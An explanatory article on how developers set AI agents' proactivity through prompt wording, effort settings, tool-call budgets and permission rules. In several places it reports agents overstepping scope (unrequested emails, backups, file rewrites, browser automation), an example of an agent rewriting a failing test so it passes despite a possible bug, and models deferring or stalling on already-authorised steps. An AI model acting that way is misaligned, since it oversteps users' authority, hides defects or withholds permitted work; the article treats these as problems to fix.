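# Setting how proactive an AI agent is with plain-language instructions

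## What is an eagerness instruction?

An eagerness instruction is a sentence or short passage that a developer puts in an AI agent's prompt to set how much the agent does without being asked. For example, changing only this instruction can make a coding agent with the same model and tools describe a bug it finds instead of fixing it. OpenAI used the word "eagerness" in this sense in its August 2025 advice to developers on GPT-5, and Anthropic gives similar advice for its Claude models under other names.

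### How an agent works

On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text, so it can explain how to repair a program but cannot open the program's files. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software sends the model a prompt, and the model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the conversation, such as search, read or edit a file, or send a message. After a tool call, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model ends its turn by producing a message and no further tool call.

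That message ends the turn. It may be a report of finished work or, as Bolin notes, a question to the user. An agent that asks a question this way does no more work until someone replies.

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its tool calls and manages its context. Bolin sometimes calls the harness the agent, while Raschka, in *Components of A Coding Agent*, uses "agent" for the loop and "harness" for the scaffold around it. Claude Code is Anthropic's harness for its own models. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and says these phases blend together.

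The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions and comes before the user's messages. It can be very short. One example in Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* is a single sentence telling Claude that it is a coding assistant specializing in Python. Codex's prompt contains much more before the user types anything. Bolin lists a description of the folders the agent may write to, guidance on when to ask the user before running a command, any instruction files the user keeps, and the name of the current folder. Each item has a role that determines how much weight the model should give it. From most to least weight, the roles are system, developer, user, and assistant. An eagerness instruction can have any of the first three roles. Developers usually want it to apply to every request, so the system prompt is the natural place for it.

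### Proactivity and default behaviour

Proactivity is how much an agent explores and does without being told to. Every model has a default level of proactivity before a developer gives it any instructions on the subject, and this default differs between models. *GPT-5 prompting guide* (Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson, 2025) describes GPT-5 as thorough by default when it gathers context. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear. The user's choice of verb also matters. Anthropic warns that a user who asks Claude to "suggest some changes" will sometimes get only suggestions, even if the user wanted the changes made.

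Kotha and colleagues define GPT-5's agentic eagerness as "its balance between proactivity and awaiting explicit guidance". They describe a spectrum of control, from systems that leave the great majority of decisions to the model to systems where ordinary program code fixes most of the steps and the model fills in small, well-defined pieces. Kotha and colleagues write that OpenAI trained GPT-5 to operate anywhere between the two. This is a developer's account of its own product, and it includes no measurements.

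Most current models also have an effort setting, separate from the prompt, that moves an agent along that spectrum by changing how much it reasons and works. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* describes its version, reasoning effort, as controlling both how much the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Lowering it therefore makes an agent explore less, even with the same prompt. Kotha and colleagues recommend pairing lower effort with wording that restrains the agent, and higher effort with wording that urges it on. That is sensible for building a product, but a developer who changes both at once cannot tell how much of the result came from the wording.

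Academic work on proactivity predates these guides and defines the concept more broadly. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, use a definition from research on organizations, where proactive behaviour is self-initiated, future-oriented action that nobody has explicitly directed. They sort existing systems into three types. Anticipatory systems predict the user's next need from context and history. Autonomous systems pursue a goal across many steps. Mixed-initiative systems regulate who should act, when, and how strongly. An eagerness instruction is a developer's attempt to settle those same questions in plain language.

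Kaur and colleagues also borrow a model of where initiative is welcome. In this model, a worker's role has a core of prescribed duties, where improvising is risky, surrounded by a zone of discretion, where initiative helps because mistakes can still be corrected. Going beyond that zone is overreach, which tends to cause conflict even when the worker means well. For an agent, the user's request sets the zone's outer limit. The request's scope is the set of actions and changes it covers, and overreach is any action outside the scope or authority the user gave, even a harmless one.

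Most of this research is about whether and when an agent should act unasked. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (Levy, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) also covers what the agent should pursue. In its example, a customer wants the boots in a pending order changed to size 8 but remembers neither the order number nor the email address. One agent asks for these details sixteen times and never changes the boots. A more proactive agent looks up the account from the customer's name and ZIP code, which Levy and colleagues call horizontal proactivity because the request already pointed to the account. It then uses the account to find the order and the order to find the right boots, which they call vertical proactivity because each need became apparent only through the one before. They trained a model to do this and found that it learned what to ask more readily than when to stop.

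### One request under two instructions

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, "the login test is failing, can you take a look?" The test, a small program that checks a larger one, logs in and checks that the session lasts 30 minutes. A colleague recently changed the login code so that sessions last 15 minutes.

The request is ambiguous. Its literal meaning is a request for an inspection, but many people who write such a sentence want the test passing again by the time they come back.

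| Step | Instruction to act by default | Instruction to wait for a clear request |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the test | Sees that the test expects 30 minutes and gets 15 | The same |
| 2. Read the test and the login code | Finds the line that sets the session length | The same |
| 3. Look at recent changes | Finds the colleague's edit | The same |
| 4. Change a file | Judges the shorter session intentional and updates the test to expect 15 | Changes nothing |
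| 5. Run the test again | Confirms that it passes | Has nothing to confirm |
| 6. Write to the user | Reports the cause, the edit and the assumption behind it | Reports the cause, sets out two possible fixes and asks which one the user wants |

The two runs are identical until the fourth step. An instruction to wait limits editing but not investigation. Anthropic's version directs the model towards research and recommendations when the request is ambiguous. The order of work matches the steps Anthropic lists for the plainer request "fix the failing tests", where Claude might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again.

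Neither setting is right in every case. If the colleague meant to shorten the session, the waiting agent has made the user send another message to get a one-line change. If the colleague made a mistake, the acting agent has rewritten a test so that it passes despite a bug, and a user who skims the final message may not notice. When a user only describes a problem or asks a question, as here, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends telling the model to report its findings and stop.

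An agent that notices untidy password-reset code nearby and rewrites it has overreached, because that work is outside the request under either reading of "take a look". Anthropic gives mild, real examples for Claude Fable 5, which occasionally drafted an email nobody had requested or made backup copies of a project as a precaution.

### Three dimensions of proactivity

"Eagerness" covers three behaviors that can vary separately: how much the agent searches and reads before it settles on an answer (exploration), whether it makes changes or only suggests them (action), and how long it continues before returning to the user (persistence).

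The two agents in the login example explored equally but acted differently. Agents can also differ in how much they explore. An agent that runs the test, sees 15 where the test requires 30, and immediately edits the number has explored very little and acted very freely. One that reads the whole login system and its history before writing a report has explored a lot and acted very little. Claude Code offers this second combination as plan mode, in which the agent explores and proposes a plan without editing the user's source files.

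An agent's readiness to act and its persistence can also vary separately. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes two habits of the model that would seem contradictory if eagerness were a single quantity. On long, complex jobs, the model sometimes stops to ask permission for a step that the original request already covered. When given an open-ended feature to build, it sometimes fixes nearby code or extends behaviour without being asked.

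Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and tested GPT-5 before release, found a similar pair of problems. Kotha and colleagues report that on small tasks the model searched repeatedly for things it already knew, while on longer ones it occasionally deferred to the user before taking action. The first problem appeared under a prompt that Cursor had written for older models and that urged thoroughness, so it doesn't reflect the model's default behavior alone. Still, the two problems needed different remedies. Cursor softened the language about thoroughness to reduce the searching, and added detail about the product, such as the user's ability to undo or reject edits, to reduce the deferring. OpenAI likewise lists over-deference and tool overuse as separate recurring problems among the startups it works with. All of this evidence comes from developers and a launch partner describing models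 they make or sell, and they don't report how often each habit appears, so it is reasonable evidence that the dimensions exist but weak evidence of their size.

"Be less eager" is therefore a poor instruction. A developer who writes it after an unwanted edit could get an agent that reads less but edits just as freely, which is worse. The companies' more specific advice tends to address particular dimensions. Under the heading of eagerness, OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* suggests a budget of tool calls, a statement of when to be thorough and a rule for when to check in with the user, all of which concern exploration and persistence. Anthropic's paired instructions to act by default or to wait for a request mainly concern action.

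### Instructions and enforced permissions

An eagerness instruction is text that the model reads along with the rest of its input and may fail to follow. A developer who wants an agent to leave files alone can write that in the prompt, or can configure the harness to refuse edits. The wording in the prompt is an instruction, while the harness setting is a permission, which software checks against each tool call after the model has produced it. The two are easy to confuse because both may look like a rule in a settings folder. Anthropic says that instructions in Claude Code shape what Claude tries to do but do not change what the harness allows, and it treats users' standing project instruction files as context rather than enforced configuration.

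Claude Code has three types of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule pauses it until the user approves, and an allow rule lets it run without approval. The harness checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. If the developer in the failing-test example combines an instruction to act with an ask rule on edits, the agent investigates, chooses a fix and attempts the edit. The harness then pauses the edit and shows it to the user. If the user refuses and gives a reason, the agent receives the reason and continues, but a refusal without a reason ends the turn.

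Permission rules can also miss commands they are meant to block. A rule that blocks commands beginning with "git push", which send code to a shared server, misses the same command when an option is inserted between the two words. Anthropic therefore warns that a rule matching a command's text is not a security boundary around the program, and points developers to sandboxing, which restricts access to files and the network however the command is written. Lecture slides from UT Austin separate what an agent can access from when it must ask, and assign control of access to limits that the operating system enforces even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing.

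A permission also cannot replace an instruction. An allow rule lets the model edit but gives it no reason to. A deny rule can stop all edits, but it cannot express "fix the test if the cause is obvious, otherwise tell me what you found", because that condition depends on a judgement about the case. Developers therefore use written instructions to guide the wide range of behavior that permissions leave open, and the outcome depends on how reliably the model follows those instructions.

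The usefulness of an eagerness instruction depends on how finely it can set proactivity and how stable the setting is. Fine control means a developer can reach settings between "always act" and "always wait", and can change one dimension of proactivity without changing the others. A stable setting holds when the agent could easily make a forbidden fix, when a session has run for hours and the harness has replaced its early messages with a summary (a step known as compaction), and when the developer switches to a newer model with different defaults.

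## How do developers tell an agent how much to explore?

Developers can adjust how much an agent explores with wording in the prompt, with the effort setting, or with a budget that software tracks. Exploration is the easiest part of proactivity to count, because every search and every file the agent opens is a separate tool call. Too much exploration makes the user wait and pay for text that doesn't change the answer, while an agent that explores too little answers from memory or edits the wrong line.

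### OpenAI's context-gathering block

Kotha and colleagues offer a block of short instructions, in "context_gathering" tags, for developers who find GPT-5's default searching too thorough. They say the block is meant to cut tangential tool calls and reach an answer sooner, but they don't explain the purpose of each line.

| Line, in paraphrase | Likely purpose | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Get enough context fast, and stop as soon as you can act | Replaces "until sure" with "until able to act" | An agent can often act on a wrong diagnosis |
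| Start broad, then move to focused queries | Keeps the agent from settling on the first place it looks | Wastes a search when the user has already named the file |
| Send varied queries in parallel and read the top results of each | Saves waiting time | No query can build on another's results, and lower results go unread |
| Keep what you have found and don't repeat queries | Stops duplicate searches | Earlier results may be out of date once the agent has edited files |
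| Stop when you can name the exact content to change | Gives a concrete test for "enough" | The content may be the wrong thing to change |
| Stop when about 70% of the top results point to one area | Lets the agent stop before every result agrees | The results may agree and be wrong |
| If signals conflict, run one more refined batch, then proceed | Prevents an endless search for certainty | The agent proceeds even if the conflict remains |
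| Trace only the code you will change or directly rely on | Keeps the agent from reading the whole program | A change can break code several steps away |
| Search again only if a check fails or something new is unclear | Moves further searching to after the first attempt | If no test covers the mistake, nothing prompts another search |

The rule that lets an agent stop exploring once it can name the exact content to change is sensible, but it can make the agent stop too early. In the failing login test, the agent can name the number in the test as something to change after its first tool call. If it stops there, it never finds the colleague's edit, the only fact that helps show whether the test or the login code is wrong.

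The 70% figure looks more exact than it is. Kotha and colleagues don't define what the model should count or explain why they chose 70 over 60 or 80. The harness doesn't calculate the share, so the model has to estimate it from the results it reads. In practice, the number probably means "a clear majority, but don't wait for all of them". Using the threshold also means treating agreement as evidence, which is reasonable when the results are independent but much less so when five web pages repeat one press release, or when the agent phrased its query around the answer it expected.

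Parallel searching saves time without necessarily reducing exploration. Five searches sent together bring back as much text as five sent one after another, and an agent searching one at a time might have stopped after the first. The instruction to search in parallel therefore works slightly against the instruction to stop early. Many current models need little prompting to search in parallel. Anthropic reports that its latest models already make most independent tool calls in parallel, and that an explicit instruction can raise the rate to about 100 percent. Claude Fable 5.1 is a partial exception. Anthropic finds that in coding work where the task only implies the next calls, the model may make them one per turn. This doesn't affect the quality of the answer, but it uses more time and tokens (the small units of text in which developers measure and pay for a model's work). Anthropic's remedy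 is to repeat one sentence after each round of results, telling the model to list what it needs next and then request together everything that doesn't depend on another result.

The block's last line, an instruction to prefer acting over more searching, needs the most care. Kotha and colleagues list the block under "less eagerness", and it is meant to reduce exploration, but this line also makes the agent more likely to edit. A developer who wants an agent that reads little and changes nothing would have to leave the line out or add a separate instruction against editing.

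OpenAI publishes no measurements for the block. The closest thing to a test is Cursor's revision of its older prompt. Cursor softened the language about thoroughness and removed the prefix "maximize_" from the label on those instructions. Kotha and colleagues report that GPT-5 then made better decisions about when to search and when to rely on what it already knew. This is useful evidence that wording affects exploration, but Cursor changed the label and the sentences together, and the account doesn't include a count of searches before or after.

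### A budget of two tool calls

For developers who want a stricter limit, Kotha and colleagues give a four-line alternative. It sets search depth to "very low", favours a quick answer over a fully correct one, and allows a maximum of two tool calls, though developers can change that number depending on how deep a search they want. To investigate for longer, the model can give the user its findings and open questions, and continue once the user confirms.

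A count is easier to check than "avoid over searching" because a developer can see in the log whether the agent made a third call. The published wording is still loose. It calls two an "absolute maximum" but begins the same sentence with "usually", so the model could treat some tasks as exceptions. It is also unclear whether five searches sent in parallel count as five calls or as one round. A developer who combined this budget with the longer block would be asking for batches of searches that exceed the limit, and would do better to state the budget in rounds.

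Kotha and colleagues call the permission to be less than fully correct an "escape hatch." They recommend including one whenever a developer limits exploration, because it makes it easier for the model to keep its search short. This probably helps because a limit alone gives GPT-5 two conflicting aims, being right and not looking any further. Elsewhere in the guide, they warn that contradictory instructions damage GPT-5's work more than that of other models, because it uses reasoning to try to reconcile them. Permission to proceed while unsure removes the conflict by lowering the standard for the answer.

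This permission is also risky because it covers the answer as well as the search, and the four lines don't require the agent to mark which parts it is unsure of. The option to report open questions helps only when the agent notices that it has some. A sentence asking the agent to state what it did not check would be easy to add and would help the user judge how far to trust the answer.

### Conditions instead of counts

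OpenAI's later advice relies less on fixed numbers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* recommends a "retrieval budget", which despite its name contains no total. For ordinary questions the agent starts with one broad search, using a few distinctive keywords, and answers if the top results support the core of the request. It searches again only under listed conditions:

- the results don't answer the core question
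- a required fact, date, owner or source is missing
- the user asked for a comparison or a complete list
- the agent has to read a particular document
- the answer would otherwise contain an important claim without support

The budget also lists bad reasons to search again, such as improving the phrasing, adding examples, or supporting a detail that the agent could safely make more general. This last item can make answers less precise, because the agent can avoid a search by writing "several years ago" instead of a date. A developer whose users need exact dates should list them among the required facts.

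OpenAI's guidance on correctness has also changed. The two-call instructions for GPT-5 allow an answer that might be wrong in exchange for speed. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI suggests telling the model to use the fewest useful rounds of tool calls, but not at the expense of correctness. After each result, the model checks whether it can now answer the core request with useful evidence, and answers if it can. The two guides aren't strictly comparable, because the GPT-5 instructions are mainly for finding the right place in a program, while the GPT-5.5 instructions are for answering questions with citations. Still, a developer who copied the older permission into a research product would be accepting errors that the newer wording is meant to prevent.

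Developers wrote forceful instructions for older Claude models that used their tools too rarely, and the same instructions made newer models use them too often. Anthropic singles out "If in doubt, use [tool]" as a cause of unnecessary calls. Almost any request leaves some doubt, so the instruction effectively tells the model to use the tool almost every time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which explores more at the start than earlier models, Anthropic advises replacing general defaults with instructions that say when to use a tool, such as when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

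Both companies still use some absolute rules. OpenAI reserves words like "always" and "never" for things that must hold in every case, such as safety rules, and recommends decision rules for judgement calls such as when to search. Anthropic still publishes a block of instructions that requires Claude to open any file the user mentions before answering questions about it. The rule is blunt, but it covers a narrow case where failing to open the file leads a model to invent what the code contains.

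Conditions fit the work better than counts, but they are harder to check. Anyone can see that an agent made three calls when the limit was two. With a condition, the model decides during the task whether a fact is "required" or whether another file would improve its understanding, and a developer can only dispute that judgement afterwards.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a user asks a research agent whether electric bikes are allowed on a city's riverside path. Without instructions on how much to explore, the agent makes seven tool calls.

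| Call | Action | Finding | Tokens returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the path and "electric bikes" | Four of the top five results report that the city has allowed them since 2023 | 2,000 |
| 2 | Open the city's page on the rule | Confirms the 2023 rule | 4,000 |
| 3 | Search for changes since 2023 | Turns up council minutes and a public notice | 2,000 |
| 4 | Open the minutes | A debate about accidents, with no decision | 8,000 |
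| 5 | Open the notice | The city suspended the rule in March | 1,500 |
| 6 | Search for news of the suspension | Turns up a newspaper report | 2,000 |
| 7 | Open the report | Confirms the suspension | 3,000 |

With a budget of two calls, the agent reads 6,000 tokens of results instead of 22,500, or about 73% fewer. The reduction in processing may be even larger, because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model after every call. The user gets an answer much sooner, but the agent wrongly reports that electric bikes are allowed and cites an official page as support.

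The permission to report open questions may not help here, since nothing in the first two results suggests a later change. The 70% rule is worse, because four of the five results agree, and that 80% agreement could let the agent stop after a single search. The GPT-5.5 retrieval budget could fail the same way, because the results appear to answer the core question and no required fact is visibly missing.

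A better instruction would tell this agent to check for later changes before answering questions about rules, prices and anything else that changes. The agent would then stop after the fifth call, having used 17,500 tokens, and skip the last two, which only confirm the city's own notice. If the city had never suspended the rule, the answer after two calls would have been right and the later calls unnecessary. A sensible budget therefore depends on how often such answers go out of date and how much a wrong one would harm the user. A developer has more information about both than a model does after reading its first page of search results.

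### The effort setting

The effort setting changes more than exploration. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, it affects every token the model produces, in its reasoning, its tool calls and the text the user sees. At lower levels Claude tends to make fewer tool calls, combine several operations into one, and begin without explaining a plan. At higher levels it may make more calls and explain more. Anthropic says it also checks more of its work, and may try an approach and redo what failed before the user sees a first reply.

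Current Claude models offer up to five effort levels, from low to max. Most default to high, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also defaults to medium, and OpenAI recommends starting there for new products built on GPT-6.2. Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal, not a strict budget, so a model at low effort will still think about a hard enough problem. Anthropic also notes that the setting shapes the final prompt its software assembles, so changing it partway through a conversation can force the system to process earlier text again. On several recent models, a developer can avoid this by changing the level for particular messages.

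The effort setting changes how much the model reasons between tool calls, which search instructions don't affect. An agent limited to two searches can still deliberate at length over what to search for and what the results mean, and lower effort shortens that deliberation too. But the setting can't make an agent search the web less while reading files as carefully as before, exempt questions about prices, or require a date. Developers need written instructions for those distinctions.

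Raising effort doesn't reliably produce better exploration. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking, unnecessary searches or even worse output when the instructions conflict, the stopping criteria are weak or the tools are open-ended. A developer who raises effort to get more careful answers therefore also needs a better stopping rule, or much of the added work may go into unnecessary searches. Anthropic describes a similar failure in Claude, where a model at too high an effort level reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it and then abandons it. With too little effort, a model misses instructions or ends long work before it is finished.

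### Where wording and effort diverge

At high effort and above, Claude Fable 5.2 thinks before almost every reply, even to a greeting, which makes simple requests slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* reports that in testing at medium effort and above, an instruction to answer without deliberating did not stop the model from thinking. It recommends a lower effort level for simple requests.

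Anthropic's general advice to developers includes an instruction to think only when it would meaningfully improve the answer and to respond directly when in doubt. Anthropic now makes an exception for Fable 5.2. The company doesn't publish the number of trials or the wordings it tried, and the finding doesn't show whether the instruction at least made the thinking shorter. The finding also covers only thinking. A model that thinks despite an instruction may still follow a limit on searches, because a tool call is a separate step that it can skip.

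On Fable 5.2, Anthropic finds that effort barely changes reply length, and it tells developers to use the prompt to control length and tone. Effort is generally described as affecting all text, so this model is a partial exception. A developer who lowers effort on it to get shorter answers will mostly get less thinking and fewer tool calls, with answers of about the same length.

Both the effort setting and written instructions affect how often a model calls tools. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.1, when set to low effort, searches less often than Claude Fable 5 did and relies more on what it remembers. This suits settled facts but is a problem for anything that changed after the model's training. Sometimes the simplest fix is to raise effort for the affected turns. Alternatively, a developer can instruct the model to search before answering when a question centres on a name it does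 not confidently recognize, or on one from a fast-moving field such as AI models or developer tools. The instruction should also tell the model to use the name exactly as the user wrote it in at least one query.

According to the instruction, partial background knowledge makes an out-of-date answer sound authoritative. A model that half-remembers a product may not look it up, so the instruction can't rely only on the model's own doubt. It also mentions fast-moving fields, which prompts a search in some of those cases because of their subject. Keeping the user's spelling helps prevent a different mistake, in which the model "corrects" an unfamiliar name to a familiar one and then finds plenty of results about the wrong thing. Anthropic gives no figures for how much searching the instruction restores.

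When Claude Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly on a complex problem, Anthropic advises raising the effort setting before changing the prompt. If the product has to stay at low effort for speed, Anthropic suggests adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the task takes several steps of reasoning.

### Budgets that software counts

When a prompt limits an agent to two tool calls, the model has to keep count itself. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that counts for the model but doesn't enforce the limit. The developer sets a token budget for everything the agent does in response to one request, including its thinking, its tool calls and their results. Anthropic's software shows the model a running countdown so that it can pace itself and finish with a report instead of breaking off halfway.

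In Anthropic's example, an agent with a task budget of 100,000 tokens audits a program for security problems. It uses 5,000 tokens on thinking and a first tool call, which returns 2,800, then 4,000 on more thinking and a second call, which returns 1,200. The final report takes 6,000. The total is 19,000 because each item is counted once, even though the harness resends the earlier messages every time. Anthropic says that effort adjusts depth, or how thoroughly the model reasons about each step, while the task budget adjusts breadth, or how much work it does overall.

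The countdown is still advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. It also doesn't suit small jobs, because the minimum budget is 20,000 tokens, more than the whole audit used. Anthropic suggests measuring how many tokens ordinary tasks use without a budget, and starting with a budget that 99% of them stay below. That is good advice for tool-call budgets too, which developers might otherwise set arbitrarily.

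Other limits are meant to hold whatever the model does. OpenAI offers a setting that caps the number of calls to its built-in tools, such as web search, in a single response and ignores further calls. As described, the cap does not cover tools that developers supply themselves. One developer's forum post, *Max_tool_calls being ignored*, describes setting the cap at 5 on OpenAI's deep research models and often seeing more than 100 completed searches. One report doesn't establish how common the problem was, and the developer may have made a setup mistake, but it is a good reason to check the log before relying on the cap to control costs.

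Anthropic also lets developers set a spending cap for agents that run on its platform. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) gives the example of an unattended research task that drifts into fetching another hundred pages, which the developer discovers from the invoice. The platform tracks the session's cost and pauses the session at the cap, and the developer can then raise or remove the cap. The pause limits the bill but doesn't improve the search. An agent that uses its first hundred fetches on the wrong question will reach the cap with little to report, so the developer still needs instructions that steer the early searches and have the agent record what it finds as it goes.

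## How do they tell it to act or only to suggest?

Developers do this mainly by deciding in advance how the model should treat unclear requests. Anthropic advises users who want an edit to write "change this function to improve its performance", because Claude may respond to "can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" with only suggestions. It isn't clear how often this happens, since Anthropic gives no figures. According to the main text of its guide, Claude "sometimes" only makes suggestions, but according to the label on the example, it always does.

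### Literal and helpful readings

"Can you suggest some changes?" has at least three readings. Literally, it is a question about ability. In ordinary use, it is a request for suggestions. It can also be a polite way of asking for the changes themselves, since people often soften an order by phrasing it as a question. A colleague can usually tell which one the speaker means, but a model in a new session has little more than the sentence and the code to go on. The same sentence could come from a programmer who wants the function improved or from one who is still deciding whether to change it.

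When someone asks for less than they want done, the literal reading of the request differs from the helpful one. Anthropic trains its recent models to follow instructions precisely, which favours the literal reading. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5*, the model doesn't infer requests the user didn't make or extend an instruction from one item to the next, particularly at lower effort. A user who wants the same formatting in every section has to write "every section".

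Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* describes the same habit and presents it as an advantage for carefully tuned prompts and for automated pipelines that need predictable behaviour. The tradeoff is reasonable for software that sends one prompt thousands of times, because the developer only has to get the wording right once, but it is worse for someone who types quickly, phrases every request differently and doesn't test any of them.

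When a model takes instructions literally, this affects its suggestions as well as its edits. If a code-review prompt asks only for high-severity issues, Anthropic warns that Opus 4.8 may investigate just as thoroughly as before, find the smaller bugs and leave them out of its report. This matters most for an agent that only suggests, because its report is all the user gets. To get full coverage, a developer can ask for every finding, with a severity and confidence level for each, and filter the list afterwards.

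Users can also resolve the ambiguity by saying why they are asking. Anthropic finds that Claude Fable 5 tends to do better when a request includes its purpose. A user who writes "I'm deciding whether this function is worth rewriting" clearly wants suggestions, while one who writes "customers are complaining that this page is slow" probably wants an edit. Not every user will give a reason, so developers who want consistent behaviour also need a standing rule.

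### The paired blocks

Anthropic publishes two such rules for the system prompt. The first, in "default_to_action" tags, makes Claude more inclined to edit. The second, in "do_not_act_before_instructions" tags, makes it wait for a request before editing.

| Clause, in paraphrase | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Act:** implement changes by default instead of only suggesting them | An unclear request leans towards an edit | How large the edit may be |
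| **Act:** if the intent is unclear, infer the most useful likely action and proceed | The model doesn't wait for clarification | Which action to take when the most useful one isn't the most likely |
| **Act:** use tools to find missing details instead of guessing | The model looks up facts such as which file to edit | Details that only the user knows |
| **Act:** infer whether the user intends a tool call, such as an edit or a read | The model may conclude that the user wants no edit | How strong the signs must be |
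| **Wait:** don't start implementing or change files without a clear instruction | An edit needs an instruction | What counts as clear |
| **Wait:** if the intent is ambiguous, default to information, research and recommendations | The model has something useful to deliver | How much research to do |
| **Wait:** edit only when the user explicitly requests it | A hint isn't enough | Whether a request covers the further edits it makes necessary |

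The act block is less forceful than its name suggests, because its last clause limits the first by requiring the model to work out whether the user wants an edit at all. A model that follows the whole block should still answer "what does this function do?" with an explanation. The ban on guessing applies only to missing details. The model still has to guess what the user wants, because searching the files won't show whether a programmer was asking for advice or for a repair.

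The wait block has two thresholds, "clearly instructed" and "explicitly requests", and some messages meet one but not the other. For example, most readers would find "The invoices should put the day first" a clear enough instruction, but it describes a result and doesn't explicitly request an edit. A developer whose users write this way could add to the block that a statement of how the program should behave counts as a request.

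Both blocks set a default, so a user's explicit request should override either one. An agent told to act by default should not edit when the user says "just tell me what's wrong," and an agent told to wait should edit when the user says "change this function." The two agents should behave much alike on clear requests, so how much either block helps a developer depends on how many user requests are unclear.

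Neither block restricts reading, but research can be hard to distinguish from action. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to look through his project's dependencies, the outside code it relies on, and help figure out why an unwanted scrollbar appeared. When he returned to his desk a few minutes later, the agent was opening the affected page in Firefox, and it then opened a test page in Safari. He hadn't told it to use browser automation and hadn't thought it could. Willison wasn't testing the wait block, but its wording might not have prevented this, because opening a browser to reproduce a fault is research and changes none of the project's files. Developers who object to such methods need to name the ones they allow, or restrict the agent's permissions.

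The wording of the two blocks has barely changed. An October 2025 copy of Anthropic's guide, written for the Claude 4 models, contains both and links the remark about suggestions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2026 the general guide, by then extended to Claude Fable 5.2, still contained both, with only two slips corrected in the first sentence of the wait block. Anthropic evidently still considers the blocks useful after several generations of models, but it publishes no test of either one, so their continued inclusion is weak evidence of how well they work.

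For payments, Anthropic recommends stricter wording than the wait block, which lets Claude act when the user explicitly asks. Claude is never to send money itself, even if a person says they have checked and approved the payment. Instead, it is to prepare a payment request for a person to release. This is a useful middle position between acting and suggesting, because the person receives nearly finished work and still makes the decision.

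### How far an action may go

The paired blocks mostly determine whether an agent edits and do little to limit how much it changes. An agent with the act block could turn a one-line fix into a rewrite without violating the block, so developers need separate instructions on scope.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to create extra files, build in flexibility that nobody had requested, and add unnecessary abstractions, which are general-purpose structures for jobs that don't need them. Its block against over-engineering allows only changes that are "directly requested or clearly necessary". It then lists four kinds of extra to avoid:

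- new features, or tidying around a bug fix
- comments and documentation on code the agent didn't change
- error handling for situations that can't happen
- helper code for something the program does only once

The list is probably more useful than the general rule. Two programmers could easily disagree about what is "clearly necessary", but they can check whether the agent added comments to code it hadn't otherwise touched. Error handling is the riskiest item, because the model has to decide what can't happen, and if it is wrong the program loses a safeguard. The block reduces this risk by keeping checks where data enters the program from users or outside services.

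For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offers a shorter version, aimed at the unrequested tidying that appears at higher effort. Anthropic also includes a warning against half-finished implementations, which is sensible because a model told strictly to keep changes small could deliver too little. Jozefiak (2026), in *I Maxed Out Fable 5 and Regretted It*, describes the kind of behaviour this version is meant to prevent. On his first day with the model he set effort to max, and it rewrote files he hadn't asked it to touch and turned a two-line fix into a refactor (a restructuring of existing code). This is one user's impression, but it agrees with Anthropic's account.

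Anthropic says Sonnet 5 limits its work to what the user asked for at low and medium effort, so the effort setting affects scope as well as exploration. Lowering effort may be enough to prevent unwanted extras on simple work, but a developer who needs careful reasoning and a small change should keep effort high and limit the scope in the instructions.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that the model can add steps and apply its own judgement about what the task should be. The recommended instruction therefore tells the model not to widen, narrow or transform the task. If the request looks mistaken, or the model knows a better approach, it should say so in a sentence and carry on with the task as asked. This protects users who have reasons they didn't explain. But if the user really is mistaken, the agent finishes the wrong job before the user reads the objection.

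A similar instruction for Claude Fable 5.1 limits the agent to the user's request or a plan the user has approved. If the agent finds anything else worth doing, it suggests it at the end. The choice between acting and suggesting therefore also arises within a single job.

Anthropic also has a more detailed rule for Fable 5.1's tendency to fix nearby code. If the model finds an existing bug, a performance concern or behaviour the task doesn't mention, it should leave it alone and report it, "unless the requested behavior cannot work without it". If the task is ambiguous, the model should build only the version that the wording and the surrounding code best support, and state that assumption. The model may check its work in any way, but it should commit permanent tests only where the task asks for them or the project already keeps them for that kind of change. Anthropic reports that the rule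 substantially reduces unrequested additions without measurably reducing task success.

Claude Fable 5.2 may instead need encouragement to act. Anthropic says developers may notice that, as a coding agent, it reports nearby problems without fixing them, or repeats existing code instead of merging it. Anthropic gives the remedy under the heading "Say who owns the code". That makes sense because a careful programmer changes their own code more freely than a stranger's, and a model can't tell from the files alone whose code it is editing. A developer who kept Fable 5.1's rule might make these problems worse.

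Instructions that limit scope can also conflict with instructions to do more. Anthropic's guide suggests that a prompt for a new analytics dashboard ask for as many relevant features and interactions as possible and tell Claude to go beyond the basics. The guide also includes a block of instructions against over-engineering, which rules out features beyond the request. If that block is in the system prompt and the user asks for a rich dashboard, the model can follow both, because the user has directly requested the extra features. If a developer puts both in the system prompt, the model has to work out which applies to each job. It is safer to use the expansive wording only for new projects and the restrictive wording only for changes to existing ones.

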